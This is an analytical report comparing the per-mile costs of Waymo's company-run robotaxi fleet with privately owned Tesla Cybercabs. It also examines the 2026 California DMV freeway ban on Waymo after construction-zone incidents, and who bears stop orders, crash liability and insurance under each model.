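Waymo could use some of the remaining time for local deliveries, another business Mawakana has in mind. It also needs part of each day for charging and cleaning. Owners' cars could help at busy times, as Musk originally proposed, without costing the company anything when idle. But many owners would want their cars during the same rush hours, so a company fleet would still have to provide much of the peak service.

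### What investors and industry figures think

Travis Kalanick, a co-founder and former chief executive of Uber, says that Waymo is "obviously" ahead of Tesla and that its main challenges are manufacturing and scale (Electrek, *Former Uber CEO says Waymo 'obviously' ahead of Tesla in robotaxi race*). He is not a neutral observer, because he is entering the self-driving business himself, but Waymo's fleet targets support his point. Tesla has the opposite problem, since it has spare factory capacity.

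In Practise's interviewee was more doubtful that Waymo wants a huge fleet of its own. They saw the current service mainly as a showcase to help Waymo persuade other companies to operate the cars. The interview predates the latest expansion plans, and 20,000 cars would be a lot for a showcase. But Mawakana's plans for licenses, deliveries and trucks also suggest that Waymo sees its own ride service as only one way to make money from its driving system.

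Investors are paying for that larger possibility. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) puts the company's value at $126 billion after its February funding round. That is about $28 million for every car in its November fleet. Sequoia Capital, DST Global and Dragoneer led the round, which suggests that experienced outside investors accepted the price. But Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Waymo's owner, was to provide $13 billion of the $16 billion.

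## Cost per mile under each model

A company and a private owner can run the same car and still pay very different amounts for each mile driven with a passenger. The difference depends mainly on how far the car drives in a year and what share of those miles it carries a passenger.

### The formula

For a robotaxi, the calculation is:

cost per paid mile = (yearly fixed cost ÷ yearly miles + running cost per mile) ÷ share of miles that are paid

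The fixed cost is what the car costs even if it never moves, such as insurance, parking and the value it loses with age. Running costs include electricity, cleaning and repairs. A paid mile is a mile driven with a paying passenger.

Suppose a car drives 60,000 miles a year, half of them paid. It has fixed costs of $18,000 a year and running costs of 44 cents a mile. The fixed costs come to 30 cents a mile, so every mile costs 74 cents. A paid mile costs $1.48, because its fare also has to cover an empty mile.

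If the same car drove only 30,000 miles a year, a paid mile would cost $2.08. It would cost almost as much, $2.06, if the car drove 60,000 miles but had a passenger for only 36% of them. Cutting empty miles reduces both the fixed and running costs of each paid mile, while driving more reduces only the fixed part, and only until the extra miles wear the car out sooner.

Utilisation also determines how soon a car pays for itself. FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that a $125,000 robotaxi earns back its price in a year at 30 trips a day, which implies about $11.40 per trip after running costs. Waymo's cars averaged only about 20 trips a day in June, based on the more than 500,000 weekly trips and 3,500 vehicles reported in Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). At that rate, the same car would take a year and a half to earn back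 its price.

### Why so many miles are empty

*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyzes the monthly figures that Waymo reports to California's utilities regulator. The figures cover 86 million miles and almost 14 million trips between August 2023 and December 2025. Passengers were aboard for 53.6% of the miles, so the average trip involved about 3.4 miles with a passenger and 2.9 without.

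The paid share was 36% in the first month, rose to between 55% and 57% by mid-2025, and then levelled off. A larger fleet helped because cars were more often close to the next passenger and drove less to reach each pickup. The average wait between trips also fell, to about 18 minutes, but the miles cars drove while waiting for a booking showed no clear trend.

By the third quarter of 2026, the paid share of miles in California was back to about half, so growth alone has not solved the problem of unpaid miles. Human drivers for services such as Uber and Lyft do not do much better, driving empty for more than 40% of their miles, according to earlier research cited by Abdelhalim.

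### Tesla's 30-cent target

Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said on the October earnings call that the company had not yet met its cost target of 30 cents a mile, 虎嗅网 reported. He said he saw a clear path to the target, and that the next steps were to raise utilisation and make pickups and cleaning more efficient.

The car and its electricity should together cost less than that target. A Cybercab bought at the retail price of $29,990 costs 10 cents a mile if it lasts 300,000 miles, and Tesla presumably builds it for less. Shahan (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Is Super Efficient*, reports that the car uses 165 watt-hours a mile, which costs about 2.6 cents.

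That leaves about 17 cents a mile for insurance, cleaning, repairs, parking and remote assistance, or $29 a day for a car that drives 60,000 miles a year. One hour of staff time per car each day, at $30, would use all of it. Tesla can therefore meet the target only if each employee looks after many cars, which fits Taneja's emphasis on cleaning and pickups.

If the target refers to every mile driven and half of the miles are empty, a paid mile would still cost 60 cents.

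### Estimates for Waymo and Tesla

The most detailed outside estimates come from Morgan Stanley. Sherwood News' *Robotaxis are the new millennial lifestyle subsidy* reports them as $1.36 a mile for Waymo and $0.74 for Tesla, including depreciation, cleaning, maintenance, charging, remote operators, insurance and parking. Other reports of the bank's research give slightly higher figures, up to $1.43 for Waymo and $0.81 for Tesla.

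It is unclear whether the bank's $1.36 a mile applies to all miles or only paid ones, but all miles seems more likely. Sherwood News values a Waymo Jaguar at $75,000 plus $120,000 of added equipment, which comes to $39,000 a year over five years. A Waymo in California drives about 63,000 miles a year, half of them paid. If the $1.36 applied only to paid miles, the total cost would be about $43,000 a year, leaving almost nothing for staff, electricity or insurance after the car and its equipment. If it applied to every mile, the total would be about $86,000.

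On that reading, a paid mile costs about $2.72 at Waymo and $1.48 at Tesla, if Tesla's cars are also empty half the time. An average Waymo trip in California, including the empty miles, costs about $8.50.

Waymo charges much more than that. FutureSearch estimates its ride revenue at about $130 million a quarter, or $20 a ride at 500,000 rides a week. After the costs Morgan Stanley counts, Waymo would have about $11.50 left per ride, or $75 million a quarter. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, still lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter, partly because Waymo also pays to develop its driving system, a cost Morgan Stanley's figures leave out.

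Morgan Stanley's *Robotaxis Enter the Fast Lane* (2026) forecasts that costs will keep falling, by about 20% over three years, and that the industry will break even by 2028. Molla, in *Where Morgan Stanley thinks autonomous taxis will be in 2032*, reports a steeper forecast for Waymo, from $1.43 to $0.99 a mile by 2028, and says the bank expects Tesla's cost per mile to fall below that of owning a car. Passengers would save money only if the fare, which also has to cover empty miles, fell below the cost of owning a car too.

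### What passengers pay

Obi, an app that compares ride prices, published the largest recent comparison of fares. It covered 94,348 rides in the San Francisco Bay Area between November 27, 2025, and January 1, 2026, according to techyes. The average fares below come from Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026), and the spring prices per mile come from later Obi data in Sherwood News.

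| Service | Average ride, winter 2025–26 | Price per mile, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | $8.17 | $4.35 |
| Lyft | $15.47 | – |
| Uber | $17.47 | – |
| Waymo | $19.69 | $9.58 |

Obi (2026) put Tesla's price at $3.20 a mile ($1.99 per kilometer) in the winter. In April, the price was 34% higher than at the end of 2025.

The figure of $9.58 a mile for Waymo probably overstates what a typical passenger pays. Dividing Waymo's average fare of $19.69 by the 3.4 paid miles of an average California trip gives just under $6 a mile. Obi's sample may contain more short rides, which tend to cost more per mile.

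Tesla's Bay Area fare is also a poor guide to driverless costs, because a safety monitor earning about $30 an hour sits in the driver's seat. At 20 miles an hour, the monitor's pay adds $1.50 to the cost of every mile driven. If half the miles are driven without a passenger, each paid mile would cost about $4.48, slightly more than Tesla charged in the spring. The $2.75 a mile from 智行汽车 is probably a better guide for a Cybercab ride, although it doesn't come from a comparable survey.

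### A robotaxi run by the company

The car in the first example is a reasonable model of a Tesla in the company's own fleet. Its cost of 74 cents a mile matches Morgan Stanley's estimate, and its 60,000 miles a year are close to what a Waymo drives in California. The split between $18,000 a year in fixed costs and 44 cents a mile in running costs is an assumption. About $6,000 a year of the fixed costs would pay for a Cybercab over five years, assuming no resale value, and the other $12,000 would cover insurance, parking and remote staff.

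Tesla would have to charge $1.48 per paid mile to cover this car's costs. At $2.75, it would have $1.27 left from each paid mile, or about $38,000 a year per car, for software development and profit. The bank's estimate was for Tesla's existing robotaxis, mostly Model Ys, so a Cybercab may be cheaper to run.

### A private Cybercab for personal use

A private buyer pays $29,990 for the car and then 59 monthly fees of $299 over five years, since the purchase includes the first month. The total is $47,631, or 79 cents a mile at 12,000 miles a year. If Tesla cut the monthly fee to the $115 that Musk suggested, the total would be $36,775, or 61 cents a mile.

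Potter calculates a cost of about $65,600 over ten years at the current fee. At the same yearly mileage, that is only 55 cents a mile, provided the car lasts ten years and Tesla doesn't raise the fee in that time.

The table adds insurance (an assumed $2,000 a year), Texas's 6.25% sales tax and Shahan's estimate for electricity to these totals. It leaves out parking and cleaning, which vary widely.

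| Cost per mile over five years | $299 a month | $115 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Car and subscription | 79 cents | 61 cents |
| Insurance (assumed) | 17 cents | 17 cents |
| Sales tax | 3 cents | 3 cents |
| Electricity | 3 cents | 3 cents |
| Total with no resale value | $1.02 | 84 cents |
| Total if the car sells for $10,000 | 85 cents | 67 cents |

The resale value is the most uncertain item, because the owner needs Tesla's permission to sell.

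*To Own or Not to Own?* (Li and Zardini, 2026) uses a cost of $31.72 a day for an ordinary car, or $11,578 a year, which is 96 cents a mile at 12,000 miles a year. It also uses 70 cents a mile for ownership and operation together, which matches the daily figure only for someone who drives about 16,500 miles a year. Someone who drives 12,000 miles probably pays between 70 and 96 cents a mile, because driving less reduces fuel costs but hardly changes insurance.

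A private Cybercab with no resale value is therefore somewhat more expensive than an ordinary car. With either a $10,000 resale value or a lower fee, it costs about the same, and with both it could be slightly cheaper. The ordinary car can leave the service area and usually has more than two seats.

However, a Cybercab's owner can read or work while riding. Li and Zardini value time in a vehicle at about $20 an hour. If that freedom were worth only a quarter as much, or $5 an hour, it would offset 20 cents a mile at 25 miles an hour, enough to cover most of the likely price difference.

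Empty miles matter less to a private owner than to a fleet. Sending the car 10 miles home from work instead of parking it downtown costs about 26 cents in electricity and does not raise the subscription fee.

Taking rides for the same 12,000 miles would cost $33,000 a year at $2.75 a mile, or $52,200 at Tesla's Bay Area price of $4.35, compared with about $12,200 for the private Cybercab. At $2.75 a mile, rides are cheaper for anyone who travels less than about 4,400 miles a year, or 12 a day. At $4.35, the break-even point is about 2,800 miles a year.

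### A private Cybercab that carries passengers

Tesla does not yet let owners earn fares, so the third case is hypothetical. The owner's break-even point is:

paid miles needed = yearly fixed cost ÷ (owner's share × fare − running cost per mile ÷ share of miles that are paid)

The fixed cost here is $11,900 a year, the same as for personal use with no resale value. Li and Zardini assume the platform keeps 25% of the fare, which was also the lower of the two figures Musk gave in 2019. They put the owner's operating cost at $6 an hour, or 24 cents a mile at 25 miles an hour. Half the miles are again empty.

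At a fare of $2.75 a mile, the owner receives $2.06 for each paid mile and spends 48 cents on that mile and the empty mile that goes with it. This leaves $1.58, so the owner needs about 7,500 paid miles a year to cover the whole cost of the car. If competition pushed the fare down to $1.48, the company's cost, the owner would need about 18,900. At the $1.00 that Musk assumed in 2019, the owner would need about 44,000, more than the roughly 31,500 paid miles of a full-time Waymo.

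The next table gives the smallest share of the fare with which an owner could break even.

| Fare per mile | 5,000 paid miles a year | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.35 | 66% | 38% | 25% | 20% |
| $2.75 | Impossible | 61% | 39% | 32% |
| $1.48 | Impossible | Impossible | 73% | 59% |
| $1.00 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | 88% |

Tesla could take a large cut of current fares and still leave a profit for an owner whose car is busy. If fares were lower, the owner would need both a generous share and a car that is in use most of the day to make a profit.

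#### Would there be enough work?

A car that worked four busy hours a day, 250 days a year, at 20 miles an hour would drive about 10,000 paid miles a year. Its owner is also most likely to need it during those hours.

Li and Zardini model this conflict in a market for shared private cars. People in the model differ in how much they travel, and each decides whether to own a car, lend it out or rely on other people's. Owners can recall their cars, but a car may be mid-trip and return late. The model therefore counts unreliable access as a disadvantage of lending.

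The study found that sharing worked only if travel was spread over enough of the day. When all personal trips and all lending had to fit into the same four hours, there was no working market. With eight hours, a market could exist only in dense areas where driverless cars cost little more than ordinary ones. With 12 or 24 hours, sharing worked under a much wider range of conditions.

In some of these markets, people who hardly travel buy cars just to lend them out. Their income has to cover the full price of the car, and the model's baseline fare is only $18.75 an hour, or 75 cents a mile. After the platform's cut and the operating cost, the owner keeps about $8 an hour. The car costs $31.72 a day, so it must carry passengers for almost four hours daily to pay for itself. If driving to pickups takes half as long as the rides, that rises to more than six hours.

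Tesla's own fleet would compete with privately owned Cybercabs for passengers. *Sharing economy in the era of full automation* (2026) models a platform that owns cars and can also rent cars from private owners. Once the platform owns 500 cars, it uses private cars only at peak hours, and above 900 it uses very few. These numbers apply to the modeled market, but the same pattern would hurt private Cybercab owners, because Tesla intends to keep most of the cars.

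The model omits the price of buying the platform's cars, and including it might make the result less severe. Maryland Smith's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) reports that platforms such as Uber are still more profitable than robotaxi operators such as Waymo. Tesla could therefore have good reason to admit private cars, but mainly when it is short of its own.

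### Changing one assumption at a time

The table below compares the three cases, assuming that the company charges only what a ride costs it. The lent car drives 10,000 paid miles a year, and its figure is the fare the owner needs to break even after Tesla takes 25%. Each row changes only one assumption.

| Change | Private, own use | Company fleet | Private, lent out | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
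| None | $1.02 | $1.48 | $2.23 | – |
| Subscription costs $115 a month | $0.84 | $1.48 | $1.94 | None |
| Robotaxis have passengers for 60% of miles | $1.02 | $1.23 | $2.12 | None |
| Owner travels 8,000 miles a year | $1.51 | $1.48 | $2.23 | Company fleet is cheapest |
| Company meets the 30-cent target | $1.02 | $0.60 | $2.23 | Company fleet is cheapest |
| Company has Waymo's cost of $1.36 a mile | $1.02 | $2.72 | $2.23 | Company fleet is most expensive |
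| Lent car has 30,000 paid miles | $1.02 | $1.48 | $1.17 | Lent car beats company fleet |

The private car costs less per mile than the company fleet only if its owner uses it for more than about 8,200 miles a year. At 12,000 miles it is already the cheapest option, so a cheaper subscription would lower the owner's costs without changing the ranking.

The lent car's good result at 30,000 paid miles is less secure because it depends on the owner running the car for 24 cents a mile, compared with 44 cents for the company. If both paid 44 cents, the owner would need a fare of $1.70 and would again do worse than the company, since the owner also has to pay Tesla a subscription and a quarter of the fares.

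The company fleet could match the private owner's $1.02 per mile at a cost of about 51 cents for every mile driven, even with half its miles empty, so it does not have to reach 30 cents to compete with a private car. For passengers to pay only $1.02 per mile, Tesla would have to charge no more than its costs, and its Bay Area fare in the spring was more than four times that amount.

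## The California freeway ban and who bears a stop order

These costs per mile apply only if a car can use the roads it needs all year. When a stop order keeps the car off those roads, its owner still has to pay for it. That owner is the company for a Waymo, but would be the customer for a private Cybercab.

### The spring incidents and Waymo's own restrictions

Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025, and by April its cars were driving into construction zones. The company described the incidents in a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One incident occurred in Phoenix on April 11 and five more on April 19. Cars drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. A Waymo safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars recognize and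 respond to closures.

On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction zone. The software had either failed to recognize the zone or prioritized avoiding another freeway hazard. This mistake differed from missing a ramp sign, so the repair after Phoenix might not have prevented it. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quotes a passenger who wrote on X that his car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police.

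Waymo's committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. The company said in Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* that its cars go through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. The known failures are a tiny fraction of that. But the total probably includes construction zones on ordinary streets, where a car that misreads the cones is moving more slowly.

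Waymo appears to have imposed this restriction itself, since its federal filing names only the company's own committee. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman mentions "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after May 18 but doesn't say who imposed them.

Waymo decided on June 8 to issue a recall, which meant a software update. According to its updated July 2 filing with NHTSA, the new software recognizes freeway construction zones better, gives them priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that enters one.

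All of Waymo's driverless cars had the update by June 29. Waymo had resumed freeway driving on June 25, but it did not restart public freeway trips until July 29, beginning in Phoenix (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). By then, passengers had been without freeway trips for about ten weeks. Waymo probably used the month between the two restarts for testing.

### What the state ordered in November

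The repair worked for a little over three months of public service. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars the next day during a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them, often so that a crew can clear the road ahead. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

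The summer update may not have covered the second incident. The update improved how a car responds to emergency vehicles when it detects a possible construction zone, but police can hold a traffic break anywhere on a freeway.

On November 11, five days after the traffic break, the DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit, which covers its commercial service, and its permit for driverless testing. It found that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) gives the fullest account of the DMV's statement.

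Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and Potter reports that it also called them "largely isolated incidents." Neither point fully addresses the DMV's main complaint, that the problem had come back after Waymo said it had fixed it. Ten cars had entered active work zones in the Bay Area on two days less than six months apart. A crew standing behind cones has little protection from a car at freeway speed, so it would be unwise to wait for a collision before acting.

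To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action and that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within the conditions it designed them for. The ban will remain if the DMV finds that problems persist. Better cone detection would therefore not be enough, because Waymo must also address the kind of mistake its car made on Interstate 280.

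The DMV had adopted new rules in April that helped it limit the ban to freeways. It can now impose targeted restrictions on location, speed, weather and fleet size, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Waymo could keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets during the ban.

The best-known earlier case, the suspension of Cruise, was much harsher. In September 2021, the California DMV (2021) gave deployment permits on the same day to Waymo and to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days later, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024.

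### What Waymo added, and what it cost passengers

Waymo itself chose to pause freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, saying this would give it time to "evaluate our performance." It gave no date for resuming them, and its help page told customers to check their estimated arrival time before booking, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

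The pause was still in force in early December. *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a December 6 Wall Street Journal report that gave no date for a return. If this pause lasts as long as the spring one, counting from the DMV order, freeway trips will resume around January 21, 2027. It could easily take longer, because Waymo could end the spring pause once it was satisfied with its own repair, but now it must also satisfy the DMV.

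For passengers, the main effect is slower trips. A ten-mile trip takes 10 minutes on a freeway at 60 miles an hour and 30 minutes on city streets at 20. The difference matters most on long journeys, such as those between San Francisco and San Jose, where Waymo serves every urban area along the way. Even before the pause in May, Google's *Freeway routes*, a Waymo help page, explained that only some riders had freeway access and that their cars did not always take the freeway.

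Faisal reports that Waymo still offered rides at six airports in December, but passengers who would have taken a freeway need to leave earlier.

The effect on fares is unclear. A slower trip costs Waymo more because it occupies a car for longer, but it is worth less to a passenger who could take an Uber on the freeway. Waymo may have to absorb some of the extra cost to keep its customers.

Waymo can afford to lose some rides. With half a million rides a week at an estimated $20 each, it loses about $100,000 a week for every 1% of rides that passengers give up. A 10% drop would cost it $1 million a week, compared with the roughly $158 million a week that Alphabet's Other Bets division was already losing. Damage to Waymo's reputation and expansion plans could cost it more, particularly in cities that have yet to let it in.

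### One driving system in every car

Waymo stopped freeway trips in Phoenix because of mistakes in California. Its cars share a driving system, so a mistake by one of them may reveal a fault in all of them. A taxi company with human drivers would have little reason to stop trips in Phoenix because a driver in San Francisco ignored a row of cones.

The June recall covered all 3,871 Waymos that could drive on freeways without a human driver, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. A software defect can affect every car that runs the same version, whereas a recall for a faulty brake part often affects only the cars from one batch.

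Cars that share software are also likely to make the same mistakes. Because they process similar scenes in similar ways, seven copies of one driving system can easily make the same error at the same roadworks on the same day, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do. Even if the software makes fewer mistakes than people do on average, one unusual set of cones can send several cars towards the same crew before anyone intervenes.

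A single incident can therefore lead to a very large recall. The flood recall followed an incident on April 20 in which one empty car encountered deep water. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recall covered both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. Waymo changed its operating rules on the day of the incident.

That speed is the strongest argument for a company fleet. Waymo's recall filing on the construction zones needed no plan for notifying owners, because Waymo was the only owner. When flash floods hit the Bay Area in the week of the freeway announcement, the company stopped its service until conditions improved (Anderson, 2026, *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S.*).

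But an operator that can stop its cars in a day does not always choose to. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the incidents in May. In November, the DMV issued its order before Waymo had announced any pause, and the public learned of both six days later.

A shared system spreads repairs as quickly as faults. Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet in two weeks in June, but a repair that doesn't fully work spreads just as fast. Tesla has this problem too, since its own Cybercabs and those it sells will presumably use the same or closely related software.

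### Why the order did not affect Tesla

The DMV's order restricted only Waymo's permits. Tesla had no driverless service in California to restrict.

California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering a driverless car commercially. A company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge for driverless rides.

| Permission in California | Waymo | Tesla |
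|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Yes | Yes, as of 2025 |
| Driverless testing | Yes, but not on freeways | No, as of 2025 |
| Driverless deployment | Yes, but not on freeways | No |
| Carrying paying passengers | In driverless cars | With human drivers |

According to a paper from the California State Assembly, 36 companies could test with a driver at the end of November 2025, but only Waymo had a deployment permit. The human drivers in Tesla's Bay Area cars a year later suggest that Tesla still had no deployment permit. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) does not need one because California's definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes systems that require a human to monitor the road.

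Waymo lost its freeway routes in California under this order. Tesla was unaffected mainly because it does not yet have permission for driverless trips on any road in the state, so its absence from the order is no evidence that its software handles construction zones better than Waymo's.

Tesla would still need a permit before private owners could use their Cybercabs on California's public roads. A late draft of the new rules, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, defines deployment to include sale and lease as well as rides for a fee. It also makes the manufacturer responsible for the permit, so an owner could not get one for a single car.

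To qualify, Tesla would have to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. It would also need a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. Tesla's unsupervised cars covered about 558,000 miles a week in October, so the distance is not a great obstacle, but the company would need the right permits to start. It would presumably also need test cars with a steering wheel and pedals for the first stage.

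### The same order against private Cybercabs

California gives its permit to the manufacturer, so a freeway order there could cover all of Tesla's driverless cars, whoever owned them. Owners would lose freeway access even though they had not caused the problem and could not fix it.

Texas, where Tesla plans its first private deliveries, is different because its authorization rule does not cover personal use. The state might restrict Tesla's ride service without directly restricting private Cybercabs. Tesla would then have to decide whether to stop those as well. Leaving them on the freeway would be hard to justify if they had the same fault, and Tesla can keep them off it by changing where they operate.

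A freeway ban would inconvenience an owner, who could still use the car on ordinary streets, but under a complete ban like the one on Cruise, the owner could not use it at all.

The table separates what the reported Cybercab terms settle from what one can only infer from them.

| After a stop order | Company fleet | Private Cybercab | Basis for the private answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses the use of the car | Operator | Owner | Contract: the car drives only where Tesla allows |
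| Monthly payments | Operator loses fares | Subscription probably continues | Inference: no reported exemption |
| Insurance and parking | Operator pays | Owner pays | Contract |
| Selling the car | Operator decides | Only with Tesla's permission | Contract |
| Fall in the car's value | Operator bears it | Owner bears it | Inference: no reported buyback guarantee |
| Compensation from Tesla | Not applicable | Probably none | Inference: no reported duty to pay |

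#### What the owner would pay

During a complete ban, an owner could cancel the Autonomy Subscription and save $299 a month. Canceling would normally immobilize the car, but the order would already have done that. The owner would lose the plan's other services, however, and might have to pay more to rejoin if Tesla had raised the price. During a ban limited to freeways, the owner would have to keep paying the full fee for a less useful car.

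A complete ban as long as Waymo's ten-week pause would cost a private owner about $2,250, including $700 in subscription fees. This estimate assumes that a Cybercab is worth nothing after five years, which means it loses about $500 of its value a month. Insurance adds about $167 a month and the subscription $299. The owner would also have to pay for another way of getting to work.

Even with Tesla's permission to sell, an owner would find few buyers for a car they could not use. Waymo can move its cars to another city after a local ban, but that does not help if a fault in the shared software has led the company to stop its cars everywhere.

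Compensation for owners is the least certain point. Tesla's right to change where the car can drive probably covers a change that a regulator demands. Owners might still get help from lemon laws, which in many states let people return a new car with a serious defect that the manufacturer cannot repair. An owner would have a better argument if faulty software led to the ban than if the state changed its rules. Even then, a court or arbitrator would have to decide whether months without permission to drive count as a defect in the car.

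#### Who has a reason to hurry

A company that loses fares has a strong reason to fix the problem. If regulators stopped Waymo completely in California, it would lose about $1 million in fares a day. Tesla would have much less at stake with privately owned cars. It would lose about $300,000 a month if 1,000 owners all canceled their subscriptions, and nothing if they all kept paying. If Tesla ran 1,000 robotaxis itself, it could lose about $7 million in fares a month, assuming 85 paid miles per car per day at $2.75 a mile.

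If the same order stopped both Tesla's fleet and privately owned cars, private owners would benefit because Tesla would want its own cars back on the road. They would have less reason to be confident of a repair if the problem affected only private cars, such as a fault in the way they leave home garages. Tesla would then have to weigh the cost of a repair against losing a small amount of subscription income and angering its customers.

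Tesla might also be slower to stop private cars as a precaution. Waymo's pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin made some passengers' trips longer, but they could book another service. If Tesla stopped a private Cybercab during the day, its owner might be at work and need a tow truck to get it home. Tesla would have to choose between leaving cars with a possible fault on the road and stranding their owners.

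#### Orders that last for hours

Some orders are much shorter. Under California's new rules, local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars during a fire or other incident. Once notified, manufacturers have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave, and no driverless cars may enter until the incident is over.

A robotaxi service can handle this easily by sending its cars elsewhere and canceling bookings in the area. It would be a bigger problem for a family that depended on a private Cybercab, because the car could carry two people out of a fire zone but could not go back for the others. An owner who was away when the fire started could not send the car home to collect anyone. It is also unclear whether an empty Cybercab parked in a driveway would count as part of Tesla's fleet and have to leave without its owner.

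## Crashes, insurance and federal approval of a car without controls

A stop order mainly affects the people who own or use the car, but a crash can also injure someone who has no contract with Tesla or Waymo. That person needs to know who was at fault and whose insurance will pay. Both are easier to establish when one company owns, runs and programs the car.

### One crash under two models

Suppose a driverless car in Austin turns left and hits a cyclist who has a green light. The cyclist breaks a leg and has $80,000 in medical bills and lost wages. If a human had been driving, the driver would have been negligent, meaning they failed to take reasonable care, and their insurer would pay up to the policy limit.

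After a crash with a driverless car, the cyclist has two main ways to seek compensation. The first is product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by its defective product. The cyclist would argue that software that turns a car into the path of a visible bicycle is defective. Texas law generally requires proof that a safer design was available, so the cyclist would need expert witnesses, making the case much more expensive than one against a careless driver. The second is owner liability. An owner may have to pay for their own carelessness, such as ignoring a warning to clean a camera, and in some states simply because they own the car.

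If a Waymo crashes, either route leads to a claim against Waymo, which wrote the software, runs the service and controls the car. Waymo therefore gains little by arguing over which of those roles caused the crash. A partner that runs the depot might share the blame if its staff left a camera dirty, but the two companies can settle that between themselves.

If the car is a private Cybercab, the cyclist would probably start with the owner's insurer, because Tesla requires owners to buy their own insurance. Texas drivers must carry at least $30,000 of cover for each injured person, so a minimum policy would leave $50,000 of the bill unpaid. The insurer could also refuse to pay, arguing that its customer was only a passenger, and the cyclist would then have to pursue Tesla. Or the insurer could pay and try to recover the money from Tesla. Muller writes that it is unclear how Tesla and the owner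 will divide the liability.

The owner would also depend on Tesla for much of the evidence. The car's data could show whether a camera was dirty or the software made a mistake, but Tesla has an interest in the answer.

| Cause of the loss | Who probably pays: company fleet | Who probably pays: private Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Software misjudges a turn | Waymo | Tesla, perhaps after the owner's insurer |
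| Someone ignores a camera warning | Waymo or its depot partner | Owner, perhaps with Tesla |
| Poor maintenance | Waymo or its depot partner | Tesla or its repairer |
| Another driver runs a red light | The other driver | The other driver |
| Hail damages the parked car | Waymo | Owner |

A Cybercab has no driver, so Tesla would find it harder to blame the person inside for a crash than to blame the driver of one of its other cars. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash to a driver who had been reaching for a dropped phone while using Autopilot, an older Tesla system that requires supervision. The jury assigned Tesla only 33%. Even so, it awarded about $243 million against the company, mostly as punitive damages.

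An owner injured in their own Cybercab might have fewer legal options than the cyclist. Tesla's usual purchase contract sends disputes to private arbitration unless the buyer opts out within 30 days. If the Cybercab contract has the same clause, it could prevent the owner from suing in court, but it would not bind the cyclist, who did not sign it.

### Who operates a driverless car in Texas and Florida

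In 2017, Texas made the owner of an automated driving system the operator of the car while the system is engaged, whether or not anyone is in the car. The rule only determines who is responsible for traffic violations.

It is easy to determine who gets the ticket for a Waymo. For a private Cybercab it is less clear, because *S.B. No. 2807*, the Texas Legislature's 2025 act revising these rules, defines a driving system as hardware and software together. The buyer owns the cameras and the computer, while Tesla supplies the software by subscription. Ticketing Tesla would be more sensible, since the buyer can't change how the car drives. But deciding who gets the ticket would not determine who pays the cyclist.

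Texas law is fairly lenient toward car owners, who usually do not have to pay just because someone else drove their car badly. They must have been careless themselves, for example by lending it to someone they knew was drunk.

Florida treats the driving system as the operator, so the passenger does not get a ticket for its traffic violations, but software cannot pay damages for an injury. Florida courts hold that an owner who entrusts a car to another person is liable for that person's negligent driving. For an individual owner, state law generally limits this liability to $100,000 per injured person and $300,000 per crash. The owner can owe up to $500,000 more for economic losses if the driver has too little insurance.

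It is unclear whether courts would extend this doctrine to an owner who entrusts the car to software. If they did, a Cybercab owner in Miami could have to pay for damage caused by a software mistake even if they had maintained the car perfectly. Florida owners therefore have more reason than Texas owners to buy a policy with a high limit.

#### Does Texas have to authorize a private Cybercab?

The Texas DMV's authorization rules do not cover cars in personal use, and the department's handout for police confirms that this applies to enforcement too. An officer at a crash could look up a Waymo on the state's website but might find no entry for a private Cybercab.

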